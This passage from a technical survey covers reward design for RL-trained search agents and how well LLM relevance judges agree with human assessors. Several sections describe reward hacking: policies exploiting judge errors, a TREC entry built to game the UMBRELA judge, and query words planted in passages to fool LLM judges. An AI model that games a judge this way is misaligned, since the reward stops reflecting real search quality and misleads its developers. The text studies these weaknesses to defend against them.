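The mean grade is 1.0 for A and 2.0 for B, so B earns the higher reward. If the reward is the maximum grade, A wins by 3 to 2. Another option is discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search quality that gives less weight to passages further down the list:

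DCG = Σ (2^grade_i − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

where i is the passage's position. A grade of 3 is worth 2³ − 1 = 7 and a grade of 2 is worth 3. The divisors for the three positions are 1, 1.58 and 2. A therefore scores 7.0, and B scores 3 + 1.89 + 1.5 = 6.4.

A wins only because the formula gives a 3 more than twice the weight of a 2. If each passage counted for its plain grade, A would score 3.0 and B 4.3. Order also matters. If A's one good passage came third, its DCG would drop to 3.5, well below B's. Normalised DCG divides the score by the best that the same passages could achieve in any order. Both lists are already in their best order, so both would get 1 and the metric would not separate the queries.

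GRPO makes the choice of formula matter more than these margins suggest. With only two rollouts and no other reward, the higher-scoring one gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1, whether the gap is large or small. Training on the mean would make query B more likely, and training on the maximum or DCG would make query A more likely by the same amount.

Which query is better depends on the question. For the birthplace question, one passage with the answer is enough, and the maximum reflects whether the query retrieved one. For a question that needs several facts, three partly useful passages may help more than one excellent passage. The mean also penalises irrelevant text, which can distract the policy when it writes its answer.

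A rollout with several searches also needs a rule for combining their scores. Suppose the first search scores 2.0 and a second would score 1.0. If the reward is the sum of the scores, running the second search raises it from 2.0 to 3.0, which encourages the policy to keep searching after it has what it needs. If the reward is the average, the second search lowers it from 2.0 to 1.5, which encourages the policy to stop early, perhaps before it has found a necessary but lower-scoring passage.

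### Paying only for new information

Suppose that B's three passages all state the same fact. A judge that grades each passage in isolation still gives them 2, 2 and 2, because each one is useful by itself. If the judge also sees the earlier passages and gives credit only for new information, B's grades become 2, 0 and 0. Query A's grades don't change, since its second and third passages already had grades of 0, so A now scores higher than B under every formula.

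| Formula | A (3, 0, 0) | B (2, 2, 2) | B if its passages repeat one fact (2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| DCG with gain 2^grade − 1 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| DCG with the plain grade | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.0 |

The same rule can apply across searches. The third search in the perfume example would then earn little, and a policy could no longer collect reward by running slight variations of a successful query.

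Repeated searches are sometimes worth rewarding. Dai and colleagues give an example in which their agent had to find Robert Jonckheere's occupation. The first search suggested that he was an astronomer but also turned up a psychologist with a similar name. The agent then searched only Wikipedia and confirmed that he was an astronomer. A rule that strictly rewards new information would give the second search almost no credit, even though checking was sensible. On the open web, where sources are often wrong, a better rule might give partial credit when an independent source confirms a disputed fact.

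### What the grading costs

A training step with 256 questions and 16 rollouts per question produces 4,096 rollouts. If each rollout runs three searches and each search returns three passages, a pointwise judge must give 4,096 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 grades. Over 500 steps, the length of Search-R1's training run, the judge would give 18.4 million grades. At 100 grades per second, grading would add about six minutes to every step and 51 hours to the whole run.

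Putting more passages in each prompt reduces the bill because the judge processes the instructions fewer times. The table is based on assumed lengths of 350 tokens for the instructions and question and 150 for each passage.

| Method | Judge calls per step | Input tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, within each search | 36,864 | 24.0 million |
| Pointwise | 36,864 | 18.4 million |
| One list per search | 12,288 | 9.8 million |
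| One list per rollout | 4,096 | 7.0 million |

The savings shrink as the lists grow, since the passages alone account for 5.5 million tokens. A 100-token explanation for every pointwise grade would add 3.7 million tokens of output, which a model generates more slowly than it processes input.

Caching grades can save more computation than using longer lists. Sixteen attempts at one question will often retrieve the same passages, so a program can store each grade and reuse it. In this example, the rollouts for each question retrieve 144 passages. If only 40 of them are distinct, the total number of grades the judge needs to give falls from 36,864 to 10,240, a reduction of 72%. If the judge's prompt contains only the question and the passage, every repeated passage can reuse its stored grade. If the prompt also contains the query, the wording of the query has to match too, and if it contains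 the earlier passages, matches will be rare. A reward for new information therefore requires more new grades as well as longer prompts.

Using a smaller judge also saves money. Dai and colleagues chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, and they note that it is free and runs locally. Liu and colleagues could use a judge with 72 billion parameters because they grade passages only when building a training set, not during every step of reinforcement learning. Neither these two teams nor Li and colleagues, who use a 14-billion-parameter judge, report how their results change with a different judge. A smaller judge is useful only if its grades match human assessments closely enough.

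### A judge that sees the reference answer

The reward in Dai and colleagues' WebFilter system includes a "retrieval-precision" component from an LLM judge. The judge makes one assessment of each rollout instead of grading documents individually. It does not measure precision in the usual information-retrieval sense, which is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant.

The policy is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which searches the live web through Google up to ten times per question. Its instructions encourage it to use search operators, such as "site:" to restrict a search to one website and "after:" to exclude older pages. The judge receives the reference answer and the policy's response, and returns two bits. One indicates whether the final answer is correct, and the other whether the search operators helped retrieval. For a well-formed response the main reward is

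R = 0.4 × (answer correct) + 0.2 × (operators helped) + 0.4 × F1

so only a fifth of the maximum has anything to do with retrieval. A simple rule, separate from the judge, checks whether any query contains an operator and pays 0.1 if the main reward is zero.

The rule, rather than the judge, raised the share of queries with operators from under 10% to over 75%. Instructions alone had not made the policy use operators regularly. Dai and colleagues trained one version with neither the rule nor the judge, one with only the rule, and one with both. The table gives the F1 score followed by the percentage of answers that another model, GPT-4o-mini, marked correct. DeepResearcher is an earlier web-search agent that can also browse pages.

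| Question set | Neither | Rule only | Rule and judge | DeepResearcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 41.2 / 63.6 | 41.4 / 64.3 | 40.1 / 63.1 | 39.6 / 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 78.5 / 82.6 | 79.0 / 86.0 | 77.5 / 85.4 | 78.4 / 85.0 |
| HotpotQA | 49.4 / 59.9 | 50.6 / 60.1 | 55.1 / 65.2 | 52.8 / 64.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 55.2 / 58.2 | 59.7 / 65.3 | 60.1 / 67.5 | 59.7 / 66.6 |
| MuSiQue | 22.7 / 26.2 | 24.5 / 27.6 | 24.5 / 29.0 | 27.1 / 29.3 |
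| Bamboogle | 64.9 / 65.8 | 64.6 / 65.2 | 73.1 / 74.3 | 71.0 / 72.8 |

Adding the judge raised the share of accepted answers by 2.7 points on average. More than half of that gain came from Bamboogle, where the share rose by 9.1 points, or about 11 of 125 questions. The share also rose by 5.1 points on HotpotQA, but it fell slightly on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. One search is usually enough to answer the questions in those two sets, so better searching may have less room to help.

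These results don't show whether judging the retrieval helped. The reward combined the judge's two bits, with the answer bit weighted twice as heavily as the operator bit, so the gain might come entirely from a more lenient check of the final answer. A version with the answer bit alone would show whether the operator bit contributed, but the paper does not include one.

The operator bit may also be less informative about retrieval than its name suggests. In one of the paper's examples, the policy had to decide which film came out more recently, *After the Apocalypse* or *Idol on Parade*. It restricted its searches to IMDb and found films called *After the Apocalypse* from 2004 and 2010. It then reasoned that it needed a 2025 anime, although the question doesn't mention one. The answer was still correct, because *Idol on Parade* came out in 1959. A judge that sees the reference answer could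 easily conclude that the IMDb restriction had helped.

In the main comparison, WebFilter has the highest share of accepted answers on all six question sets. Its lead over DeepResearcher is between 0.4 and 1.5 points, or two to six questions per set. WebFilter's MuSiQue result is inconsistent, at 30.0 in the main comparison and 29.0 in the ablation, and the lower figure would put it behind DeepResearcher. A Search-R1 model that used only Wikipedia had a higher F1 than WebFilter on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

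In an earlier version of the paper, Dai and colleagues add that many errors occur because the model retrieves the right information but misinterprets it. A reward for retrieval can't correct those errors, no matter how accurate the judge is.

### Using the grades to train the retriever

Search-R1 and most later systems train only the policy, but Liu and colleagues also use the judge's grades to improve the retriever. The policy's reward is still exact match, so the policy cannot increase it just by producing passages that the judge grades highly.

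Liu and colleagues first train an agent in the manner of Search-R1, using the off-the-shelf retriever E5. The agent attempts the training questions, and the retriever proposes 20 candidate passages for each of its queries. They rank the candidates by whether the agent went on to answer correctly with each passage, and break ties by the judge's relevance grade. The top passage becomes the positive example if it led to a correct answer and has a grade of at least 60. Otherwise, they discard the query. Fifteen lower-ranked passages serve as negative examples.

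The retriever then learns to place the positive passage closer to the query than the others. For an input x, made of the original question and the current query, training minimises

L = −log [ exp(sim(x, z⁺)) / Σ exp(sim(x, z)) ]

where z⁺ is the vector of the positive passage, sim measures the similarity of two vectors, and the sum runs over the positive passage, the negatives and the passages for other queries in the batch. The loss falls as the positive passage becomes more similar to the input and the rest become less similar.

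Liu and colleagues then retrained the agent with the new retriever, used the agent's improved queries to build new training data, and trained the retriever again. A third round brought no further gain. They compared the final retriever, Agentic-R, with E5 and with REPLUG, a method that trains a retriever on how much each passage raises the probability of the reference answer after a single search. The figures are exact-match scores averaged over seven question sets.

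| Search agent | E5 | REPLUG | Agentic-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own agent | 41.74 | 41.78 | 45.00 |
| R1-Searcher | 41.67 | 40.81 | 43.64 |
| SimpleDeepSearcher | 37.17 | 37.69 | 39.43 |

Part of the 3.2-point gain with the team's own agent comes from that agent having trained with an earlier version of Agentic-R. The other two agents had not, so their gains of about 2 points are better evidence that the passages improved. The team's agent also made about 10% fewer searches on HotpotQA and 15% fewer on TriviaQA with Agentic-R than with REPLUG. In the Travolta example, Agentic-R returned an article on *Urban Cowboy* for the agent's first query. The article named the bar, Gilley's Club, and one more search found the bar's founder.

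An ablation after the first round of training compares the judge's relevance grade with a test of utility, which checks whether the passage led to a correct answer. The average was 42.26 with both measures, 41.14 without the answer test, and 40.60 without the relevance grade. The grade therefore contributed slightly more, although the answer test came first in the ranking. One likely reason is that the answer test has only two outcomes, so many of the 20 candidates must tie and the grade decides their order. A passage can also pass the answer test without helping, if the agent would have succeeded anyway, and the minimum grade of 60 could keep such passages from becoming positive examples. The differences are small, however, and come without any measure of variation between training runs.

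### Grades that need no reference answer

WebFilter's judge always receives the reference answer, and Agentic-R's judge usually receives an answer inferred from the reference answer. Of the three systems, only R3-RAG rewards the policy with document grades that the judge gives without any reference. Rewards of this kind are rare elsewhere too. Lin and colleagues' 2025 survey lists nine representative reward functions for search agents, none of which uses an LLM to grade retrieved passages. Its discussion of reward design mentions step rewards from language models in one sentence. Newer systems may also use LLM grades of retrieved passages as rewards.

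R3-RAG's reward still depends on a reference answer. The judge grades the documents from each search between 0 and 1, and the algorithm multiplies the step's reward by 0.6 if the rollout's final answer is correct, by −0.2 if it is wrong and by −0.1 if the policy never answers. A program and a second model check the answer against the reference. Li and colleagues chose this design so that the relevance reward would not interfere with training the policy to answer correctly.

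The negative factors penalize failed rollouts more when the retrieved documents are better. Documents with a grade of 0.9 add 0.54 to the reward for a successful rollout but subtract 0.18 from the reward for one that ends with a wrong answer. Documents with a grade of 0.1 subtract only 0.02 in the same failed rollout. This gives the policy an incentive to search badly when it is likely to fail. A factor of zero for failed rollouts would remove this incentive, and a small positive factor would reward good searches that preceded a wrong answer.

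Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues fine-tuned their model on about 51,000 rollouts generated by the larger DeepSeek-V3. They then trained it with PPO on 8,192 questions from HotpotQA. Their ablation covers an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two other question sets.

| Training | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 53.7 | 29.6 | 41.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then answer reward | 59.0 | 31.4 | 45.2 |
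| Fine-tuning, then answer and document rewards | 61.0 | 32.2 | 46.6 |

The answer reward added 3.6 points, and the document reward added another 1.4. Li and colleagues attribute the additional gain to more frequent feedback, since a policy can find a relevant document long before it can answer a hard question. They trained their models twice to check reproducibility but do not report how much the results differed between runs, so the 1.4-point gain may be partly due to chance.

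The outcome factor can't be computed for a question with no known answer. A developer could drop it and reward relevance alone, but the policy could then score well by collecting relevant documents without using them. Wang, Wei and colleagues saw a version of this problem with DeSA, when prolonged training on a retrieval reward caused final-answer accuracy to collapse. R3-RAG avoids the problem by relying on the reference answer, so its results don't show how a document grade would perform without one.

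## How well LLM judges agree with human relevance assessors

A document grade can be used as the sole reward only if the judge is usually right. Information-retrieval researchers have tested this for years because they want LLMs to replace the people who grade search results. Most of the evidence comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Teams run their search systems on the same queries and submit ranked lists of passages. NIST pools the top passages from those lists, and its assessors grade each one for relevance. To test an LLM judge, researchers have it grade the same query-passage pairs and compare its grades with the assessors' grades.

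### Two measures of agreement

The simplest comparison counts how often the judge and the assessor give a passage the same grade. Some matches happen by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of passages on which the LLM judge and the human assessor agree, and p_e, the chance rate, is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same mix of grades at random. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate.

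Suppose an assessor calls 40 of 100 passages relevant, and the judge accepts 32 of those 40 and 18 of the other 60. They agree on 74 passages, 32 that both accept and 42 that both reject. The judge accepts half of all passages, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.48.

Researchers can also score every search system twice, once with each set of grades, and compare the resulting rankings. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D):

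τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A tau of 0.9 means that the rankings disagree on 5% of the pairs.

### The Bing experiments

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) describe in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* how Microsoft's Bing came to rely on LLM grades. In their public test, an in-house version of GPT-4 graded 3,000 query-document pairs from a 2004 TREC collection. Across 32 prompts, its agreement with human assessors ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.64. Asking the model to score topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall grade raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while asking it to simulate five judges lowered kappa by 0.13.

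The team then reworded the best prompt in 42 ways without changing its meaning. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and nothing in the wording showed which versions would do well. A published kappa therefore applies only to the model and exact prompt tested.

Human assessors also disagree with each other. Thomas and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.52 from an earlier study in which a second group of trained assessors regraded TREC documents. In another study they cite, assessors who saw a document again repeated their first grade only 52% of the time. By that standard, GPT-4 with a good prompt matched human assessors. But the best prompt included a written description of what the searcher wanted. Thomas and colleagues expect less accurate grades for ordinary queries, which don't come with such a description. The queries that a search agent writes also lack one.

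Bing compared graders' judgments with the preferences of the people who had made the searches. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, at a twentieth of the cost, while Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate. Outsiders can't check these figures because the data are private. Retraining parts of Bing's ranker on the LLM's grades produced about six months' worth of improvement in one step, which suggests such grades can be good training data. However, the ranker learned from existing grades, whereas a search agent keeps producing new queries in response to the judge.

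### Modest kappa, high tau

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) released *UMBRELA*, an open-source version of Bing's method that uses GPT-4o. They tested it on five years of TREC data with four relevance grades. Kappa was between 0.31 and 0.37 on the four grades, and between 0.42 and 0.50 after they merged the grades into relevant and irrelevant. Tau was between 0.87 and 0.94.

The gap arises because a system's score averages over many passages. Suppose a share p of a system's passages is relevant, and the judge passes relevant passages at rate a and irrelevant ones at rate b. The expected share that passes is

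a × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

The judge in the kappa example has a = 0.8 and b = 0.3. A system with 40% relevant passages would score 0.50 on average, and one with 60% would score 0.60. The judge gets about a quarter of the passages wrong and still ranks the systems correctly. Given enough passages, any judge will rank systems correctly if a is greater than b and both rates are the same for every system, so a lenient judge that meets these conditions raises all the scores without changing their order.

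Tau is also higher when the comparison includes weak systems, because any judge can tell them from strong ones. It is lower when scores are averaged over fewer queries. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, used UMBRELA at the TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, where 19 teams submitted 77 ranked lists per query. NIST assessors graded the passages for 27 queries without help from an LLM. Tau was 0.890 when the researchers ranked systems by their scores across all 27 queries, but 0.553 when they calculated it separately for each query and averaged the values.

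The lower figure is closer to the situation in GRPO, which compares rollouts for a single question. A group may contain only five rollouts, each with a few retrieved passages, so errors are unlikely to cancel out.

The NIST assessors were stricter than UMBRELA. Among the passages UMBRELA gave its top grade, they agreed on 263 but gave 384 the second-highest grade. Some disagreements came from differences in interpretation. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave its top grade to a passage on recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the assessor considered irrelevant. The study had no second group of assessors, so it can't show how much of this disagreement would also occur between two people.

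### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 track replaced short queries with requests of two or three sentences, which are closer to a research agent's work. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues broke each request into smaller topics and based a passage's grade on how many it covered in detail. Several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the passages, and NIST assessors also graded those for 22 of the 105 requests. The organisers again report high agreement between model and human grades on whole systems, with more variation on individual requests.

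Agreement is weaker among the best systems. The same ten systems rank highest on the published human and automatic scores, with the same systems in first and second place. But the two sets of scores order 11 of the 45 pairs among those ten differently, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.51. Four of the ten have human scores within 0.003 of one another, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

*It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) makes a fairer comparison with people, in a test of retrieval between images and captions. OpenAI's o3 reached a kappa of 0.57 to 0.61 with each of three annotators, who reached 0.64 to 0.68 with one another. Comparing o3 with the annotators' majority vote would have overstated its agreement with a person.

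Agreement also depends on the metric. According to *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), LLM and human grades on Portuguese collections ranked systems similarly on normalised DCG but not on precision over the first ten results. A reward that averages pass-or-fail grades is a precision score, so a high rank correlation on DCG is weak support for using it.

These studies mostly use large proprietary models. The judges in WebFilter and R3-RAG are smaller, and their agreement with people could be lower.

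### The circularity objection

Ian Soboroff, who works on TREC at NIST, argues that researchers should not use LLM grades to evaluate search systems. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024), he points out that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as retrieving it. An LLM that grades results is therefore another search system, and the evaluation measures how closely other systems resemble it.

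No system can therefore score higher than the judge's own ranking. If a better system finds a relevant document that the judge marks irrelevant, that system's score falls. The same limit applies to human grades, but Soboroff regards human performance as the right ideal for a tool that serves people. In training, a policy would lose reward for finding good passages that the judge wrongly marks irrelevant.

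Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the 2024 track. Tau fell from 0.89 over all systems to 0.51 among the 20 best, where about a quarter of the pairs were in opposite order in the LLM and human rankings. Strong systems are hard to separate, so two groups of people might also disagree more about them. But these are the systems that researchers need to compare when they claim an advance.

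A team from Clarke's university designed one entry in the track to exploit the judge. The team pooled results from 15 searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and ranked the passages by those grades and by further LLM comparisons. The entry came 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors.

Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every team used the judge as a component. They reordered each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new lists with the same grades. Tau with the human ranking fell to 0.63 overall and to −0.40 among the top five systems, where seven of the ten pairs were in opposite order in the two rankings. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA but 0.68 to 0.72 under human grades.

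*DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) describes a real example of this, an entry whose prompt tells a model that it is a "strict TREC UMBRELA listwise reranker". Clarke and Dietz also cite evidence that LLM judges favour rankings made by LLMs, which is a concern when the judge and the policy come from the same model family.

### Replies to the objection

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), an early statement of the circularity problem, offers two possible answers. The judge may need too much computation to run as a search system, or it may have information that the search system lacks. The first answer has weakened, since a search system can easily use an LLM to reorder a few dozen passages. Soboroff accepts a form of the second, that a judge tuned on human grades for the test queries could usefully measure systems that haven't seen those grades. WebFilter's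 judge has a comparable advantage because it sees the reference answer, but a judge for open-ended questions usually doesn't see one.

Thomas and colleagues reply, more practically, that they select their judge by how well it agrees with real searchers, so the standard comes from outside the model. They also suggest treating training on LLM grades as distillation, in which a cheap model learns from an expensive one and some imitation of the teacher does little harm. Even Soboroff accepts that LLM grades may be useful as noisy training data.

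Clarke and Dietz's simulation supports that concession. Reordering by UMBRELA's grades consistently improved the systems' scores under human assessment, so the grades were worth optimising for. They became misleading when UMBRELA was also used to evaluate the result. A developer can therefore reasonably train on LLM grades, provided they use human assessors or an independent test to check whether the policy improved.

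### Query words planted in a passage

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) compared nine LLMs with NIST assessors on 4,222 passages. The passages that a model wrongly labelled relevant tended to contain many of the query's words. For GPT-4, these passages contained 80% of the query words on average, compared with 69% for the passages it correctly labelled irrelevant.

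One test of whether the query words caused the errors used passages of 100 randomly chosen words, with the query inserted at a random position. All of these passages should have been graded 0. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of them the top grade, "perfectly relevant". Two longer prompts reduced the problem, and GPT-4o largely avoided these errors. All the models made more errors when the query was inserted into a real but irrelevant passage, although GPT-4 usually graded these 1, for "related", rather than higher.

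The team also put a sentence before each passage claiming that the passage contained the exact answer. This fooled the models less often than planted queries did, and most of the large models gave every random-word passage a 0.

Kappa did not reliably predict these weaknesses. Judges with a higher kappa tended to make fewer errors on the planted passages, but the basic prompt did much worse on them than the other prompts despite its good kappa. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) disputes how general the effect is. The two judges it tested were little affected by planted queries and keywords but highly vulnerable to inserted whole sentences.

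A search policy chooses the query, though it can't edit web pages. If the policy copies the user's wording, a search engine that matches words will return pages that repeat the question, including some that don't answer it. A judge that overvalues shared words would reward the policy for copying.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

A judge's accuracy depends on the mix of passages in the test. In the study by Alaofi and colleagues, assessors rated 33% of the passages relevant. Combining that share with each judge's published precision and acceptance rate gives approximate values for a and b.

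| Judge and prompt | Accuracy | Relevant passages accepted (a) | Irrelevant passages accepted (b) | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3 Opus, with explanation | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4, basic | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Command-R+, basic | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o is more accurate than GPT-4 here because most of the passages are irrelevant and GPT-4o rejects more of those. If 60% were relevant and the rates stayed the same, GPT-4 would be right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 74%. Training is supposed to change this mix, so the judge that is more accurate at the start may not be later.

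The larger problem is that b, the rate at which the judge accepts irrelevant passages, is an average over many kinds of irrelevant passage. Suppose the reward is the share of retrieved passages that the judge accepts. Its expected value is b + (a − b)p, where a is the rate at which the judge accepts relevant passages and p is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant. With a = 0.8, b = 0.3 and p = 0.4, the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. If the policy learns to search better and raises p to 0.6, the expected reward rises by 0.10 to 0.60.

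Suppose instead that p stays at 0.4, but the policy finds irrelevant passages that the judge accepts at a rate of 0.6. The expected reward is now 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.68, a gain of 0.18. This is almost twice the gain from finding more relevant passages, although the policy is no better at searching. Even if it stopped finding relevant passages, its expected reward would be 0.60, the same as that of the policy that had learned to search better.

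An agreement study could easily miss this weakness. If 2% of irrelevant passages had a feature that made the judge accept them every time, the judge's accuracy on the original mix would fall by less than one percentage point. But a policy that learned to retrieve only those passages would earn the maximum reward. Random errors partly cancel over many rollouts, but training reinforces any error the policy can reproduce. Trained policies do learn to exploit their judges.

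### Testing a judge before training

Developers can look for such errors before training. The procedure below combines methods from these studies with a check on how the judge behaves when the policy selects for high grades.

1. Collect about 500 passages from the untrained policy's own searches, and give the judge exactly the prompt that training will use. If 300 of the passages are irrelevant and the judge accepts 30% of them, the margin of error on b is about five points either way.

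2. Have two people grade every passage independently. Compare the judge with each person separately, and use the agreement between the two people as the benchmark.

3. Choose the prompt on half the passages and measure a and b on the other half. When Thomas and colleagues did this with 1,000 random splits, the prompt that won on the first half always beat the plainest prompt on the second. Break the two rates down by type of question, since a good average can conceal a subject on which the judge accepts almost everything.

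4. Build passages meant to mislead the judge, at least 50 of each kind. The developer knows the right grade for most of them in advance, so they need little human grading.

| Test passage | Right result |
|---|---|
| Random words with the query inserted | Reject |
| A real passage on another subject with the query inserted | Reject |
| An irrelevant passage that claims to contain the exact answer | Reject |
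| A passage on the right subject that repeats the question without answering it | Reject |
| A passage that answers the question for a different person with a similar name | Reject |
| A relevant passage with unrelated sentences inserted | Grade no higher than the original |
| A passage that answers the question without using its words | Accept |

5. Compare the highest acceptance rate among the passages that the judge should reject with the reward for good searching. In the example above, a policy that raised p to 0.6 would earn 0.60. If the judge accepts any kind of misleading passage more often than that, and the search engine can return such passages in quantity, the policy could earn more by collecting them. The developer should change the prompt or the judge and repeat the test on new passages.

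6. Run the untrained policy 16 times on each of a few hundred questions and pick the rollout that the judge scores highest. People then grade passages from these rollouts and from randomly chosen ones, without knowing which are which. If the judge's favourites contain no more relevant passages than the others, its grades are unlikely to teach the policy to search. If b is much higher among the favourites, selection is already finding the judge's errors.

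The test needs repeating during training, with passages from recent rollouts, because the policy will retrieve passages that it didn't retrieve at the start. At Bing, trained assessors regrade a sample of the LLM's recent work every week, and the system regrades a fixed set of queries to detect sudden changes. Large shifts are rare there, and when they are investigated, the LLM turns out to be right as often as the assessors.

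## Judging each search step

An outcome reward doesn't show which search helped, a difficulty known in reinforcement learning as the credit assignment problem. In *CriticSearch*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve people's assessments of each search in 20 rollouts with the labels that an outcome reward implies. Those labels rate every search in a rollout as good if the rollout succeeded and bad if it failed. The agreement score was only 0.32.

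One alternative is to let the policy continue many times from each step and average the results. With ten continuations per step, this method scored 0.48 and required dozens of extra rollouts. LLM judges that read the rollout scored between 0.54 (Qwen2.5-7B) and 0.81 (Gemini-2.5-Pro). The paper doesn't define the score. If it is the share of matching labels, coin flips would get about 0.5, so Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest judge, would be barely better than chance.

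IG-Search and ECA assign credit without a judge, but they need the reference answer because they calculate its probability. A judge can assess a search by reading it, so it could in principle work without a reference answer, but every judge-based method below still uses one somewhere.

### Comparing alternative next steps

In ordinary GRPO, the rollouts in a group can differ from the first query onwards, which makes it hard to tell which difference mattered. Samarinas, Chang and Zamani (2026), in *Truncated Step-Level Sampling with Process Rewards for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, compare single steps instead. Their method, SLATE, has the policy write five alternative next steps from the same starting point. Each alternative contains some reasoning followed by either a query or a final answer. A judge, Gemma3-27B, explains its assessment and then scores each part −1, 0 or +1. The reward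 for step t is

search: r_t = r_think + r_query

answer: r_t = r_think + r_answer + 0.1 × (4 − t)/4

Here r_think scores the reasoning, r_query scores the query, and r_answer is the judge's comparison of the answer with the reference. The last term is a bonus for answering early, and 4 is the maximum number of steps.

Suppose the five alternatives for the first step of the perfume question score 2, 1, 1, 0 and −1. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 1.02, so the best alternative has an advantage of 1.37 and the worst −1.57. All five contribute to the update. The program then picks one to continue from at random, favoring those with higher advantages, and here it would pick the best one 64% of the time. It runs that query, adds the results to the context, and has the policy write five alternatives for the second step.

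The search engine therefore runs once for every five alternatives, which saves search calls. But the judge needs up to 40 calls per question, two for each of 20 alternatives, and it scores each query before the search runs. (According to the paper's text, the judge also considers the retrieved documents, but neither the paper's algorithm nor its judge prompt includes them.) Without the search results, the judge can reject a vague query such as "singer" but can't detect when a sensible query finds nothing.

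The early-answer bonus is tiny, but GRPO enlarges its effect. Suppose that at the third step one alternative gives the correct answer and earns 2.025, while the other four propose further searches that are redundant but not flagged by the judge, and earn 2 each. GRPO turns this gap of 0.025 into an advantage of 2 for the answer and −0.5 for each search.

### What the variance proof assumes

Samarinas and colleagues argue that SLATE's advantages are less noisy than those of ordinary GRPO. If the reward for a rollout is the sum of its step rewards, R = r_1 + … + r_T, then the advantage for any one step also varies with the quality of all the others. With G rollouts in a group, its variance is

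(1 − 1/G) × Var(R)

SLATE fixes everything before step t and uses only that step's reward. With k alternatives, the variance is

(1 − 1/k) × Var(r_t, given the earlier steps)

If four steps have unrelated rewards, each with a variance of 1, Var(R) is 4 and the variance for a single step is 1. With equal group sizes, SLATE's advantages would have a quarter of the variance. The theorem gives this T-fold reduction under three assumptions:

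1. Given the earlier steps, a higher reward now does not tend to come with lower rewards later.
2. Step rewards are independent of one another, given the earlier steps.
3. Rewards vary by about the same amount at every step.

The first assumption alone is enough to show that the variance doesn't increase on average. That assumption is plausible but not certain. The judge's prompt penalises redundant queries, so a thorough first search could leave later ones with little new to find and lower their scores. Independence is harder to accept, because each query in a multi-step search is meant to build on the last.

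The reduction in variance also comes with a drawback that the theorem doesn't cover. SLATE's advantage for a search doesn't depend on anything that happens afterwards, including whether the final answer is correct. If the judge approves of a query that leads to a wrong answer, the failure doesn't lower that query's reward, whereas in ordinary GRPO it would. Samarinas and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may introduce bias and expect the bias to be small if the judge is well calibrated, but they don't report how often Gemma3-27B agrees with people.

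### Testing SLATE's two components

The ablation uses a 7-billion-parameter policy and four multi-step question sets. The figures are exact-match scores.

| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SLATE | 0.451 | 0.413 | 0.247 | 0.494 | 0.401 |
| (a) Full rollouts with judge rewards | 0.443 | 0.401 | 0.236 | 0.481 | 0.390 |
| (b) No judge rewards | 0.440 | 0.393 | 0.218 | 0.457 | 0.377 |
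| (c) Exact match at the final step only | 0.437 | 0.387 | 0.205 | 0.444 | 0.368 |
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.382 | 0.196 | 0.432 | 0.361 |

Removing the judge lowered the score by 2.4 points and removing the shared starting points lowered it by 1.1, so the judge seems to matter more. But the paper describes variant (b) as truncated sampling with a sparse exact-match reward, and variant (c) as truncated sampling with exact match at the final step and no scores for reasoning or queries. These appear to be the same, yet their results differ by 0.9 points. If they are the same, that difference is noise, and it is nearly as large as the effect of truncated sampling. If they aren't, the paper doesn't make clear what (b) rewarded.

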